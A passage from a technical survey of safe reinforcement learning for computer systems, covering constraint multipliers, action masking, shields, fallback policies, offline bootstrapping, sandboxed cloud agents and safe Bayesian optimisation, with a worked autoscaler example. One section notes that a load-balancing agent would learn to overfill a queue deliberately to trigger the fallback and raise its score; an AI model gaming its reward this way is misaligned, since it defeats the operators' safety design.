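An estimate of harm can also trigger an intervention before the limit is broken. Liu, Choi and Han (2021), in *OnSlicing*, a second slicing system from the same researchers, trained a network to predict how much more harm would occur that day if a conventional rule took over immediately. The rule does take over when

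$$\text{harm so far} + \mu + \eta\,\sigma \;\ge\; \text{the day's allowance},$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted harm, $\sigma$ its uncertainty and $\eta$ a caution setting, unrelated to the step size above. The invented service may have about 69,000 late requests a day. Suppose it has had 58,000 by early evening, and the network predicts another 6,000 under the rule, give or take 3,000. With $\eta = 2$ the total is 70,000, and the rule takes over. Without the margin for uncertainty it would be 64,000, and the agent would continue.

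On a testbed, OnSlicing had a violation rate of 0.06% over the whole period of live learning. An agent with a fixed penalty in its reward exceeded 30% at times. The estimator alone doesn't explain the difference, because OnSlicing also used a multiplier and started from a policy that imitated the conventional rule. The method needs a safe rule, and it can't undo a single very harmful action taken between two checks.

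Prediction errors matter most when the limit is tight. The predictor in Nagib and colleagues' system had a typical error of 4.4, apparently in milliseconds, on latencies from 0 to 50. That error is nearly as large as the stricter limit of 5 milliseconds, and the system had more violations when they tightened the limit.

### When the limit is wrong or the measurement is late

Suppose an engineer misplaces a decimal point and sets the example's limit at 1% instead of 0.1%. Nine replicas stay within that limit, so the multiplier stays at zero, the agent runs nine all day, and the training logs show full compliance. If the limit is set to zero instead, the multiplier passes 12.5 after seven rounds and never falls, so the agent keeps ten replicas permanently. That is a good result in this example, but a real service always has a few late requests, so the multiplier would keep rising and the agent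 would add replicas up to the cap.

A surge in load can make a reasonable limit impossible to meet. If the load rises to 2,500 requests a second and nearly every request is late, each round adds about 500 to the multiplier, so ten rounds take it to about 5,000. After the surge, the multiplier falls by at most 0.5 a round, so it needs nearly 10,000 rounds to return to normal. During that time, the agent will run an extra replica even if it prevents only one request in 100,000 from being late. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes a similar build-up when training starts with an unsafe policy and a tight limit. It replaces the running total with a weighted average that gives old violations less and less weight.

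A separate multiplier for each state would confine this problem to the overload. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a study of automated driving, learns such multipliers. They are zero where the limit is easily met, finite on the boundary, and in theory infinite where no action can meet the limit. For an autoscaler, a very high multiplier could alert operators that the service needs more capacity than the cap allows.

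The limit may also be set on a faulty measurement. If the monitoring software ignores rejected requests, as in the earlier example, a single replica satisfies any limit on late requests, so the constrained agent would shut down the other nine. Harm to neighbouring jobs also needs its own measure and limit.

Late measurements make violations longer. If each reading in the worked example arrives two rounds late, the opening run of violations lasts 11 rounds instead of nine. The agent then alternates between three rounds at nine replicas and nine rounds at ten. The average is still exactly 0.1%, but each violation after the opening run lasts three times as long.

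*SLO-Scaler* (2026) puts the feedback delay of ordinary threshold scaling at 30 to 90 seconds, long enough for a burst of traffic to break the SLO. It forecasts the probability of a violation, with a confidence interval, and uses the forecast to restrict scaling decisions. The controller can then act before late requests appear in the measurements, but if the forecast is too optimistic, the service can break its SLO even while the controller stays within its limit.

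## Checks and fallbacks on each action

A limit on average harm still allows individual harmful actions, so engineers also put checks between the agent's choice and the live system. These checks range from removing only the actions that cannot work to taking control away from the agent until the system has recovered.

### Masking impossible actions

The hypothetical autoscaler cannot add replicas beyond its cap of 20. An engineer could let the agent try anyway and reduce its reward each time, or mask the action, which means setting its probability to zero before the agent chooses.

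A policy network usually gives each action a score $z_a$, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

The mask replaces the logit of an impossible action with a large negative number. If adding, removing and changing nothing have equal logits, each has a probability of 1/3. If adding is masked, the other two each have a probability of 1/2.

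Masking also changes what the agent learns. Suppose the agent chooses "change nothing" and receives a return of 1. Without a mask, the update moves the logits for "remove", "change nothing" and "add" in the proportions −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3. With the mask, the proportions are −1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the logit for "add", the impossible action, stays where it was. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that this is a correct update for the masked policy. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem still applies.

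Researchers compared masking invalid actions with penalizing them in a small strategy game where a worker gathers resources. Larger maps have more invalid actions. On the largest, a unit picked at random was valid only 0.34% of the time. Masked agents averaged 40 points on all four map sizes. The best penalty also reached 40 on the smallest map, but no penalty produced more than one point on the other three.

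Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, offer an explanation. Suppose the autoscaler starts training in a busy season and spends weeks at 20 replicas, with a penalty for every attempt to add one. Each penalty lowers the logit for "add". Because the same network handles every state, the logit also falls at ten replicas, a state the agent has not yet visited and where adding is perfectly valid. Under their assumptions, the probability of the action when the agent first gets there is at most

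$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K_T$ is the accumulated downward push after $T$ updates. With three actions and $K_T = 5$, the agent would try adding a replica at most 0.2% of the time. A bonus for random behaviour limits the decline but slows learning.

However, agents come to depend on the mask. When Huang and Ontañón removed it after training, the average score fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest. Zabounidis and colleagues address this by also training the network to predict which actions are valid. Agents that used these predictions scored 43.2, compared with 43.9 with the true masks. Agents on a cluster seldom need such predictions, because the rules of the control interface are available whenever they act.

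### Actions typed by the control interface

Khilji and colleagues propose building those rules into the actions themselves. Each action would be a typed call to the control plane, the part of the cluster software that accepts commands, and would specify its precondition, cost and reversibility. For the invented service, "remove one replica" might require at least two running replicas, save the cost of one, and take five minutes to reverse. Software could generate the mask from the preconditions. It could also use the reversibility field to require a person's approval before a deletion, which a plain mask cannot do. The paper does not test typed actions for orchestration.

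An engineer also has to decide what happens after the interface rejects an action. Doing nothing leaves a scheduler's jobs waiting, even though it looks like a cautious default. Khilji and colleagues re-tested the scheduler DeepRM against the heuristic Tetris* with delayed observations. Under their first rule for handling outdated decisions, Tetris* did nothing in 68.6% of the affected steps. When they switched to a first-fit rule, Tetris* stayed competent and DeepRM's lead shrank by about 63%.

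### Correcting an action to the nearest safe one

Removing the tenth replica is possible but harmful, so a mask built from the interface's rules would allow it. The operators can add a rule of their own. If each replica handles 100 requests a second and should run at no more than 80% of capacity, the service needs at least

$$\frac{800}{100 \times 0.8} = 10 \text{ replicas}.$$

When the agent proposes nine, the check sends ten to the cluster. At 900 requests a second, the minimum is 12 (11.25, rounded up). Above 1,600 requests a second, the minimum exceeds the cap of 20, so the check needs another instruction, such as running all 20 and alerting an operator.

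The rule makes exploration much safer. In the earlier example, an agent that set the replica count directly made 72 random draws a day, and about 25 of them overloaded the service. The check raises any draw below ten to ten, about 32 times a day, and none of these trials delays a request at this load. The agent can still try 11 to 20 replicas, where a mistake only costs money. The rule also holds when the reward's weights are wrong, as they were when the agent preferred nine replicas to ten.

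If an action sets several amounts, the check can choose the safe combination closest to the proposal, a method called projection. Suppose an agent proposes giving three tenants 50%, 40% and 40% of a network link, which adds up to 130%. The closest allocation that fits takes ten percentage points from each, leaving them with 40%, 30% and 30%.

A proposal of 60%, 50% and 50% leads to the same allocation, and so the same reward, although it is further from being feasible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. On the invented service, every proposal from one to nine replicas earns −0.0450, the reward for running ten, so the agent cannot learn from the reward that nine is closer to acceptable than one. Making the projection the last layer of the policy network does not help, because that layer removes the part of the learning signal that would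 point back towards the safe region.

SafeSlicing's capacity network is one way to avoid aliasing. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simpler one, a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. With a penalty of 0.001 per replica corrected, a proposal of nine replicas would earn a reward of −0.0460 and a proposal of one would earn −0.0540.

### Shields that plan ahead

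The ten-replica rule considers only the present load. A shield also blocks actions that are harmless now but could make a later violation unavoidable. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one in three steps:

1. An engineer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows", and supplies a rough model of everything the environment might do.
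2. Software treats the model as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move, and computes the states from which the controller can stay safe forever.
3. The shield permits every action that is certain to keep the system in those states, and blocks the rest.

In one example, the level in a water tank must stay below 100 litres. The inflow can reach two litres a second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to 100 before it can close, so the shield blocks opening above 93. The software produced the shield from a game with 602 states in less than a second.

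The autoscaler has the same problem, because new capacity takes time to arrive. Suppose the load can rise by at most ten requests a second each minute and a new replica takes five minutes to start. If the agent removes a replica now, it can order a replacement at its next decision, a minute later, and the replacement will be ready five minutes after that. By then the load could have risen from 800 to 860 requests a second, which needs 11 replicas (10.75, rounded up). The shield therefore keeps 11 where the simpler rule kept ten. It must also make the agent add a replica if 11 are running and the load passes 820, because changing nothing would then be unsafe. The operators pay for one more replica, but if the model is right, utilisation never exceeds 80%.

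A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace unsafe choices afterward. Replacing choices works even with a policy that has finished learning. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. In a driving simulation, Alshiekh and colleagues' unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In an Atari game, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score.

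*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents trained with a shield outperformed agents given one only after training, because an agent trained without a shield may learn a strategy that conflicts with it. For example, if an autoscaler had learned to run nine replicas and the shield forbade that many, the shield would have to correct it repeatedly.

### Which action the update should record

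When a check replaces an action, the learning algorithm has two actions and one reward. Suppose a table-based agent at ten replicas proposes removing one, the check replaces this with "change nothing", and the next reward is −0.0450.

| What the agent records | Entry for "remove" | Entry for "change nothing" |
|---|---|---|
| the proposed action and the reward | moves towards the value of staying at ten | no update |
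| the proposed action, the reward and a penalty | moves lower | no update |
| the executed action and the reward | no update | moves towards its true value |
| both actions, with a penalty on the proposed one | moves lower | moves towards its true value |

With the first method, the agent learns to value removal about as much as changing nothing, so it has no reason to stop proposing it. The third method records what really happened, but it can fail if every entry starts at zero and every reward is negative. The entry for "remove" then stays at zero, the highest value in the table, so the agent proposes removal at every step except when it explores, and the check overrules it every time. Recording both actions avoids this problem.

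The best choice also depends on the algorithm. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recording the executed action suits off-policy algorithms better than on-policy ones. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another rule chose, while on-policy algorithms assume that the current policy chose them. Huang and Ontañón tested a similar mismatch. Agents that sampled from the masked probabilities but updated with the unmasked ones needed 49% of the training period to solve the largest map, compared with 18% for correct masking.

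Penalties can also hurt performance. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the only agent to find the best route ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty for corrections. The agents with penalties learned worse routes. Neither of the two crediting methods they discuss guarantees that the final policy is safe without the shield, so the shield has to stay on after training.

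### A fallback policy for a load balancer

Some harm builds up over many actions that each look acceptable. In *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019) let the agent act freely until the system enters a dangerous state, then hand control to a simple rule. They call this "training wheels" and tested it on a simulated load balancer with ten servers of different speeds.

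For each request, the agent picks a server and a timeout. If the server has not answered before the timeout, the load balancer sends a copy of the request to another server. This helps when the first server is slow, but under heavy load the copies can fill the queues faster than the servers empty them.

The design has four parts:

1. **The unsafe region.** The system is unsafe when any server has 100 or more requests waiting. The researchers really want requests to arrive more slowly than the servers can handle them, but that is hard to measure directly, and a long queue is a visible symptom.
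2. **The switch.** The fallback policy takes over and sends each request to the shortest queue, with no copies. This drains the queues as long as total demand is below total capacity.
3. **The return of control.** The agent resumes only when every queue is empty. Returning control at 99 requests would let the same policy cross the threshold again almost at once.
4. **The penalty.** The agent loses extra points for the time that the fallback is active.

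The agent minimises

$$\sum_i (t_i - t_{i-1})\,M_i \;+\; \beta \sum_i (t_i - t_{i-1})\,F_i$$

where $t_i$ is the time of step $i$, $M_i$ is the number of unfinished requests, and $F_i$ is 1 while the fallback is active and 0 otherwise. The first sum has the same form as Decima's penalty. With $\beta = 500$, a second under the fallback counts as much as 500 more unfinished requests for a second.

Without the second sum, the agent would learn to rely on the fallback. At the start of training, its choices are random and the shortest-queue rule does much better, so the quickest way to raise the score is to overfill a queue so that the fallback takes over. With the large penalty, doing this no longer raises the score.

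Mao and colleagues also prove that if the best policy never enters the unsafe region, forbidding the region does not change which policy is best. The proof assumes an infinite penalty, while the experiment used 500, and the proof doesn't show that training will find the best policy. Whether the best policy stays out of the unsafe region also depends on the threshold. If engineers set it at five waiting requests instead of 100, the best policy might cross it regularly, and the agent would have to learn a worse one.

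The experiment made three changes without warning: small requests became more common, the request rate doubled, and the servers swapped speeds. After each change, the agent's old policy soon drove a queue past 100, and the fallback took over. Frequent violations after a long quiet period also made the agent explore more, and it gradually settled on a new policy. The longest queue stayed below 300, and response times stayed under the 100-millisecond target, although according to an appendix on early training, the agent "rarely exceeds" it. Without the fallback, an agent's queues grew without bound within the first 1% of the experiment.

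The adapted policies cut average and 90th-percentile response times by 9.8% on the first workload and 11.5% on the third, compared with the best fixed heuristic for each. The fallback alone did poorly at the 90th percentile because it never sends copies. A fallback therefore doesn't need to perform well as long as it is stable.

Load balancing suits this design because decisions are frequent and their effects show quickly. In the experiment, the agent increased exploration only if the fallback had been inactive for 500,000 actions. The hypothetical autoscaler makes one decision a minute, so it would need 347 days to take that many actions. Mao and colleagues set such thresholds by hand and doubt that the same values would work on other systems. Their on-policy training also discards all data collected while the fallback is active, which can be a large share just after a workload change. They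 suggest off-policy methods but did not test them.

### Two agents with two kinds of limit

A scheduler can combine a check on each action with an estimate of later harm. In *Energy-Efficient Task Scheduling for Data Centers via Dual-agent Constrained Semi-MDP Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ye and Strbac (2026) use two agents, one to pick a task from up to ten that are waiting and another to pick a server for it. Both agents receive the same reward, which falls as electricity costs rise, so they gain by postponing non-urgent tasks until power is cheap.

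Server capacity is a hard limit, so a shield removes every server without enough free processors before the second agent chooses one. The shield checks only one step ahead, like the masks described above. Deadlines are a soft limit because whether a task finishes on time depends on many later choices. The first agent handles them with a constraint-value network, a version of the cost critic from the previous section. This network predicts future deadline overruns and gives urgent tasks priority.

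The test used tasks from a 2020 trace of Alibaba's machine-learning clusters. Four to ten tasks arrived in each 15-minute interval over a simulated day. An optimisation program computed the lowest possible daily cost, $107.22.

| Method | Cost above the optimum |
|---|---|
| Two agents with the safety mechanism | 1.07% |
| Two agents without it | 3.85% |
| PPO | 6.16% |
| Genetic algorithm | 14.17% |
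| First in, first out | 28.65% |

The final measure of deadline violations was 0.18 with the safety mechanism, within the tolerance of 0.25, and 1.11 without it. The safe version was also cheaper, perhaps because the agents spent less training on useless choices. The comparison removes the whole safety mechanism, so it can't separate the shield's contribution from that of the constraint-value network.

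The published formula for picking the next task also mishandles negative values. It multiplies each task's estimated value by an urgency weight and picks the task with the highest product. The values are negative because they represent costs. If two tasks each have a value of −10 and their urgency weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the products are −8 and −2, so the formula picks the less urgent task. The low violation figure suggests that the working software handles the sign differently, but the paper does not mention a correction.

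### Letting the agent tune a trusted scheduler

Engineers can also prevent the agent from choosing individual placements. *Learning to Score* builds on the two steps that Kubernetes and similar schedulers use to place a job. Filters first remove every machine that lacks capacity or breaks another hard rule, such as a required region. Scoring functions then rate the remaining machines, for example by how full they are or how long the job's data would take to download, and the job goes to the machine with the highest weighted total. The agent sets only the weights of eight scoring functions, so even if it chooses them badly, the job still goes to a machine that passed the filters.

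The agent has five tries per experiment, the first with the default weights. Its reward comes at the end:

$$\frac{\text{best score in the five tries} - \text{default score}}{\text{default score}}$$

In a simulator of serverless computing, where the provider runs short functions on demand, the agent trained on three types of cluster with 30 to 180 machines. On ten similar test set-ups, it improved the score by 33% over the default weights. It also beat the best conventional tuning method there, by 20% according to the paper's results section but 12% according to its abstract, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. On ten less familiar set-ups, with 200 to 400 machines and new kinds of cluster and workload, it beat the default weights by 20% and the best conventional method by 6%. Tuning barely helped on a uniform cluster with only a few functions.

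This design limits what a bad trial can do, but the reward doesn't discourage bad trials. Suppose the default scores 0.50 and the agent's four trials score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.60. The reward is 20%, the same as if the three poor trials had each scored 0.50. Ignoring poor trials encourages useful exploration in a simulator, but on a live cluster each one would slow down real jobs. The filters wouldn't prevent this because they check capacity and placement rules, and weights that pack jobs tightly can pass those checks and still cause interference on the network and disks.

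For the invented service, the equivalent agent would choose only the utilisation target of the Kubernetes rule, between 60% and 80%. At a steady load, the worst trial would run 14 replicas instead of 10, and no request would be late.

### Wrong models and old readings

The ten-replica rule assumes that a replica can handle 100 requests a second. If a new software release cuts this to 80, ten replicas run at full capacity and the check still approves them, although the service now needs 13. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that their shields depend on a model in the same way, and argue that this is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state. The shields' guarantee no longer holds once the real system does something the model rules out. Operators can reduce the risk by measuring each replica's capacity continuously and using a cautious estimate of it in the rule.

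Old readings weaken a check even when its model is right. If the hypothetical shield receives load figures that are five minutes old, it has to allow for 11 minutes of growth instead of six. A reading of 800 could become a load of 910 by the time a replacement is ready, so the shield has to keep 12 replicas running all day instead of 11.

Delayed readings can also make a fallback policy dangerous. The bare threshold rule that Khilji and colleagues simulated handled readings up to two seconds old but did much worse when they were five seconds old or more. At ten seconds, its swings repeatedly took utilisation to about three times capacity. A rule modelled on the Kubernetes autoscaler stayed steady under the same delay. Engineers therefore need to test a fallback with the delays it will face in service before relying on it.

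A model can also be too conservative. If a new release raises each replica's capacity to 120 requests a second, nine replicas can carry the load at under 80% utilisation. A check that still uses the old figure of 100 will raise every proposal of nine replicas to ten, so the agent never collects evidence that the figure is out of date. Either an engineer has to update the figure, or the system needs a safe set that it can expand through cautious trials.

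## Learning without harmful trials on live users

In the last example, a fixed check kept the hypothetical service at ten replicas after a new release had made nine enough. To find this out, someone has to try nine or predict the result well enough to risk the change. Operators can run the trials where they don't affect live users, such as on old logs, in a simulator or on a copy of the cloud. They can also let the agent learn on the live service, but allow only settings that look safe even on a pessimistic reading of the data so far.

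### Learning from the old controller's logs

The easiest source of experience to obtain is the log of the service's current controller. Each entry records a state, an action, a reward and the next state, which is all that many learning algorithms need. Training on such a log is known as offline reinforcement learning.

Suppose the Kubernetes rule has run the invented service for a year with a target of 80% utilisation. The rule's tolerance band sometimes kept nine replicas at loads of up to about 790 requests a second. The log therefore contains some evidence about utilisation of up to 88%, but none about eight replicas at 800 requests a second.

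This gap can lead the agent to wrong value estimates. When the agent updates the value of a logged step, it adds the estimated value of the best action in the next state, which may be an action the old controller never took. If the agent's network overestimates the value of running eight replicas, the error spreads to every state that leads to that choice. On a live service, the agent would soon try eight replicas and observe the actual result, but the log contains no such trial to correct the estimate. The usual remedy is to restrict the agent to actions similar to those in the log, which also limits how much it can improve on the old controller.

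### AWARE: the old rules act while the agent learns

Qiu and colleagues built AWARE around this kind of learning. To measure what happens without it, they first ran the FIRM autoscaler on 16 workloads in a five-node Kubernetes cluster, with load traces from Microsoft Azure. They compared FIRM with the standard horizontal and vertical autoscalers.

| Training episodes | SLO violations, as a multiple of the rules' | Processor utilisation, compared with the rules |
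|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 56.1 | 32.3% lower |
| 101–200 | 22.2 | 42.9% lower |
| 201–300 | 12.7 | 22.1% lower |
| 301–400 | 10.1 | 10.0% lower |

The rule-based controller violated the service-level objective five times per 100 episodes, while the agent violated it about 280 times in its first 100. The agent needed around 400 episodes to overtake the rules. Each episode had 100 decisions, so at one decision a minute, the hypothetical service would run for about four weeks with a worse controller than the rule-based one.

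AWARE moves the agent through three stages:

1. **Bootstrapping.** The Kubernetes autoscalers make every decision. The agent trains on the record of what they did, with a second model that keeps it to actions like those in the record.
2. **Live training.** Once the average reward reaches a threshold, the agent takes over and continues to learn on the running workload.
3. **Serving.** When recent rewards are high enough on average and vary little enough, AWARE stops updating the policy. If either condition fails later, live training resumes.

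Until training converged, SLO violations were 16.9 times lower for the bootstrapped agent than for one that learned from scratch. Processor utilisation was 47.5% higher and memory utilisation 39.2% higher. But an operator would want to know how AWARE's violations compare with those of the Kubernetes rules, which are the realistic alternative.

Qiu and colleagues switch to live training when the measured reward reaches 130, the reward that the Kubernetes rules earn, and describe this as the point where the agent has caught up. Yet they report that a higher threshold led to endless bootstrapping because the measured reward always stayed below it. This suggests that the system measures the reward of the rules, which are in control during bootstrapping. If so, reaching 130 doesn't show that the agent is ready. The published procedure also has no step for returning from live training to bootstrapping,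 although they say that operators of high-stakes applications can keep the rules in control during retraining.

Bootstrapping works only with off-policy algorithms. For on-policy ones such as PPO, Qiu and colleagues suggest building a simulator from the logs, but they did not test one.

### Adapting to new and changed workloads

A policy that suits one application may do badly on another. When Qiu and colleagues moved trained agents to different applications, the reward per episode fell by 45.6% on average, and the agents needed about 230 episodes to recover. On a platform with thousands of tenants, each tenant would therefore face a new round of harmful trials.

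AWARE reduces the retraining through meta-learning: it trains across many workloads so that adapting to a new one takes less data. A second network reads the 20 highest-scoring episodes recorded for an application and condenses them into 64 numbers, which capture properties such as how strongly latency depends on processor time and how the load rises and falls. The agent receives these numbers along with its usual readings, so a single policy can treat different workloads differently.

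Qiu and colleagues generated 1,000 applications by randomly combining 16 types of code segment. They trained the second network on 800 applications, which took about 312 hours, and tested it on the other 200. They report that AWARE adapted 5.5 times faster than transfer learning, which starts from the weights of an agent trained on another application. However, all 1,000 applications came from the same 16 types of segment, so the test is weak evidence of how well AWARE would adapt to an unfamiliar kind of workload. The researchers acknowledge that such workloads still require training.

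Familiar workloads change too. A shift from low to high load cut the reward by 21.8% and led to about 107 episodes of retraining. AWARE checks recent rewards after each episode and starts retraining when they have dropped by about 2.6%. In the tests, this kept the reward within 3.6% of a fully trained policy's, with 3.1 times fewer SLO violations than an agent that never retrained. A more sensitive trigger caused constant retraining. Such a trigger reacts only after the service has deteriorated, and the agent retrains on live traffic unless operators hand control back to the rules.

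### Practising in a copy of the cloud

A language-model agent that manages a cloud account can delete a database or open a firewall, so letting it learn by trial and error on live infrastructure is dangerous. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) proposes splitting the agent's work into an exploration phase in an isolated environment and an execution phase on the real infrastructure.

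Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to update all the network gateways in an account. The agent first creates a gateway in a separate test account, tries several ways of updating it, and writes what worked as an explicit program. It runs the program on the real gateways only after other software has checked it for errors and against formal versions of the operators' policies. They also want limited access rights, logs of every action, a way to roll back failed changes, and a person who takes over when the agent gets stuck.

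They did not build this system, but their small experiment with four agents shows why it might help. The agents performed simple tasks with virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud. An agent that wrote command-line instructions succeeded in every trial of creating machines, while one that clicked through the web portal succeeded in a third of its trials. On updates to existing machines, no agent succeeded more than 67% of the time. One update required the agent to save a machine's disk image, destroy the machine and create a new one from the image. Three of the four agents failed to save the image. On a live machine, such a failure could lose data if the agent had already destroyed the machine. The agents used models of the GPT-4 generation, so these rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

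A test account still costs money, and creating resources in it is slow. Yang and colleagues therefore also call for "cloud gyms", simulated clouds in which an agent could practise thousands of times. Existing training environments mostly contain games or synthetic tasks, but a useful gym would have to reproduce a cloud's resources, functions and billing.

Even a perfect copy of the software has no users, so a test can miss harm to them. An agent might learn to update a gateway by deleting it and creating a new one. In the test account this takes two minutes and harms nobody, so it scores as well as an update in place. On the real network it would cut off every tenant behind the gateway for those two minutes. The engineer has to send artificial traffic through the test gateway and lower the agent's score when connections drop.

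Simulators for narrow controllers leave out similar things. If a simulator gives each replica of the invented service a fixed capacity of 100 requests a second, the agent never learns what happens when a neighbour's batch job slows three replicas down. SafeSlicing's simulator also underestimated real latencies. Rare load spikes, price changes and outages can make real conditions differ further from the simulation, and Yang and colleagues expect agents to adapt to these during the execution phase, when trials can do harm.

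### Trying only what looks safe

If some learning has to happen on the live service, the agent can estimate the risk of each setting before trying it. The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the results to search for the best setting in few trials. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) explains how SafeOpt works and where its safety guarantee fails.

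The model is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown results at different settings as random variables that follow a joint normal distribution, with stronger correlations between settings that are close together. After measurements $y_t$ at $t$ settings, it gives every other setting $x$ a prediction and an uncertainty:

$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^{T}(K_t+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x)-k_t(x)^{T}(K_t+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_t(x)$$

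Here $k$ is the assumed covariance between two settings, $k_t(x)$ lists the covariances between $x$ and the measured settings, $K_t$ holds those among the measured settings, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The formulas assume an average of zero before any data, so an engineer first subtracts the expected average from the measurements. The agent may try $x$ only if the pessimistic end of the interval $\mu_t(x) \pm \beta\,\sigma_t(x)$ meets the limit.

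In the invented service, the share of late requests is zero at ten, 11 and 12 replicas, so it gives no warning of what happens at nine. The 99.9th percentile of latency is a more useful measure of safety because it changes gradually. If it is below the latency limit, at most 0.1% of requests are late, so this is the same SLO in another form. At a steady 800 requests a second, the invented service's 99.9th percentile is 55% of the limit with 11 replicas, 75% with ten and 135% with nine.

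The agent starts at 11 replicas, which the operators know to be safe. Before any data, the model assumes an average of 70% at every setting with a standard deviation of 40 points, and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring settings, 0.81 between settings two apart, and so on. Assume also that measurement noise is negligible. With a single measurement $y$, the formulas then reduce to

$$\mu(x) = 70 + \rho\,(y-70), \qquad \sigma(x) = 40\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

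where $\rho$ is the correlation between $x$ and the measured setting. With $y = 55$ and $\beta = 2$:

| Replicas | Correlation with 11 | Predicted latency (% of limit) | Standard deviation | Pessimistic bound | May the agent try it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 56.5 | 17.4 | 91.4 | yes |
| 9 | 0.81 | 57.9 | 23.5 | 104.8 | no |
| 8 | 0.73 | 59.1 | 27.4 | 113.8 | no |

The safe set now includes ten, so the agent removes one replica and measures 75%. The prediction for nine becomes $70 + 0.9 \times 5 = 74.5$, with a standard deviation of 17.4 because nine is next to a measured setting. With these correlations, the older reading at 11 no longer affects this prediction. The bound is 109.4%, so the agent stays at ten.

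The same procedure solves the problem of the faster release. If each replica can now handle 120 requests a second, the reading for ten replicas might be 38% of the limit. Once the operators discard the readings from the old release, the bound for nine replicas falls to 76% and the agent can try running nine.

SafeOpt tries the setting with the widest confidence interval among the safe settings that could be the best or could enlarge the safe set. The original version extends the safe set using a Lipschitz constant, a known limit on how fast the result can change between settings. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) drops the constant and takes the safe set directly from the confidence bounds, as the worked example does.

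### Where the confidence bounds come from

SafeOpt's guarantee is that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the true result lies within the bounds at every setting and every step. If so, the agent never tries an unsafe setting. This depends on $\beta$, and the 2 in the example is only a convention. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) likewise illustrates its method with intervals of two standard deviations. One of the proven formulas that Fiedler and colleagues discuss is

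$$\beta_t = \lVert f\rVert_k + R\sqrt{2\,\bigl(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta)\bigr)}$$

where $R$ bounds the noise and $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most that the measurements so far could have revealed. The first term, the norm of the unknown function $f$, measures how irregular it is by the standards of the assumed correlations. To compute $\beta$, an engineer needs an upper limit on this norm before running the experiment, and Fiedler and colleagues argue that ordinary engineering knowledge rarely supplies one. As far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a rule of thumb instead, which invalidates the guarantee.

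A larger $\beta$ is a remedy with a drawback. With $\beta = 3$, the bound for ten replicas in the worked example would be 108.8%, so the agent would stay at 11 permanently.

Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative, LoSBO, whose safety depends on a Lipschitz constant instead of the norm. In their experiments it was safe and found better settings than the existing method on several classes of function. But the Lipschitz constant is also hard to estimate for computing systems. In the simplest textbook queue, delay is proportional to $1/(1-u)$, where $u$ is utilisation. The latencies of the invented service follow this formula, and the factor is 3.7 with 11 replicas, 5 with ten, 9 with nine, and infinite with eight. Going from 11 replicas to ten raises latency by 20 percentage points of the limit, and going from ten to nine raises it by 60. An engineer who took 20 points per replica as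 the Lipschitz constant would conclude that latency with nine replicas could reach at most 95% of the limit, when it is actually 135%.

The Gaussian process has the same weakness. Its pessimistic bound for nine replicas was 109.4%, so the agent correctly avoided nine, but the true value of 135% was outside the model's interval. If the latency limit were a quarter higher, every measured percentage would shrink by a fifth. Ten replicas would measure 60%, the bound for nine would be 96%, and the agent would try nine and exceed the limit at 108%. One fix is to model a quantity that changes more evenly, such as the reciprocal of latency, which in this queue falls in a straight line as utilisation rises.

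### SCOPE: small steps under a power limit

*SCOPE* (Kim, Pervaiz and colleagues, 2022) gives up the formal guarantee. It adjusts a server's hardware while a program runs, to finish the work quickly without exceeding a power limit. It chooses among 1,920 combinations of settings, including the processor's clock speed, the speed of shared parts such as the cache, and the number of active cores. Kim and colleagues argue that Lipschitz assumptions fail here because power use can change drastically from one second to the next.

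SCOPE starts from a setting that the user knows to be safe and repeats three steps. It measures power and progress every second, and moves on immediately if power exceeds the limit. It then lists the untried settings within a fixed distance $\gamma$ of the most recent safe one, and keeps those whose predicted power is under the limit:

$$X_c = \{x \text{ untried} : \lVert x - x^s\rVert \le \gamma\}, \qquad X_s = \{x \in X_c : f_y(x) < P\}$$

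Here $x^s$ is the last safe setting, $f_y$ the predicted power and $P$ the limit. Finally, it switches to the setting in $X_s$ with the best predicted progress. If $X_s$ is empty, it switches to the setting with the lowest predicted power.

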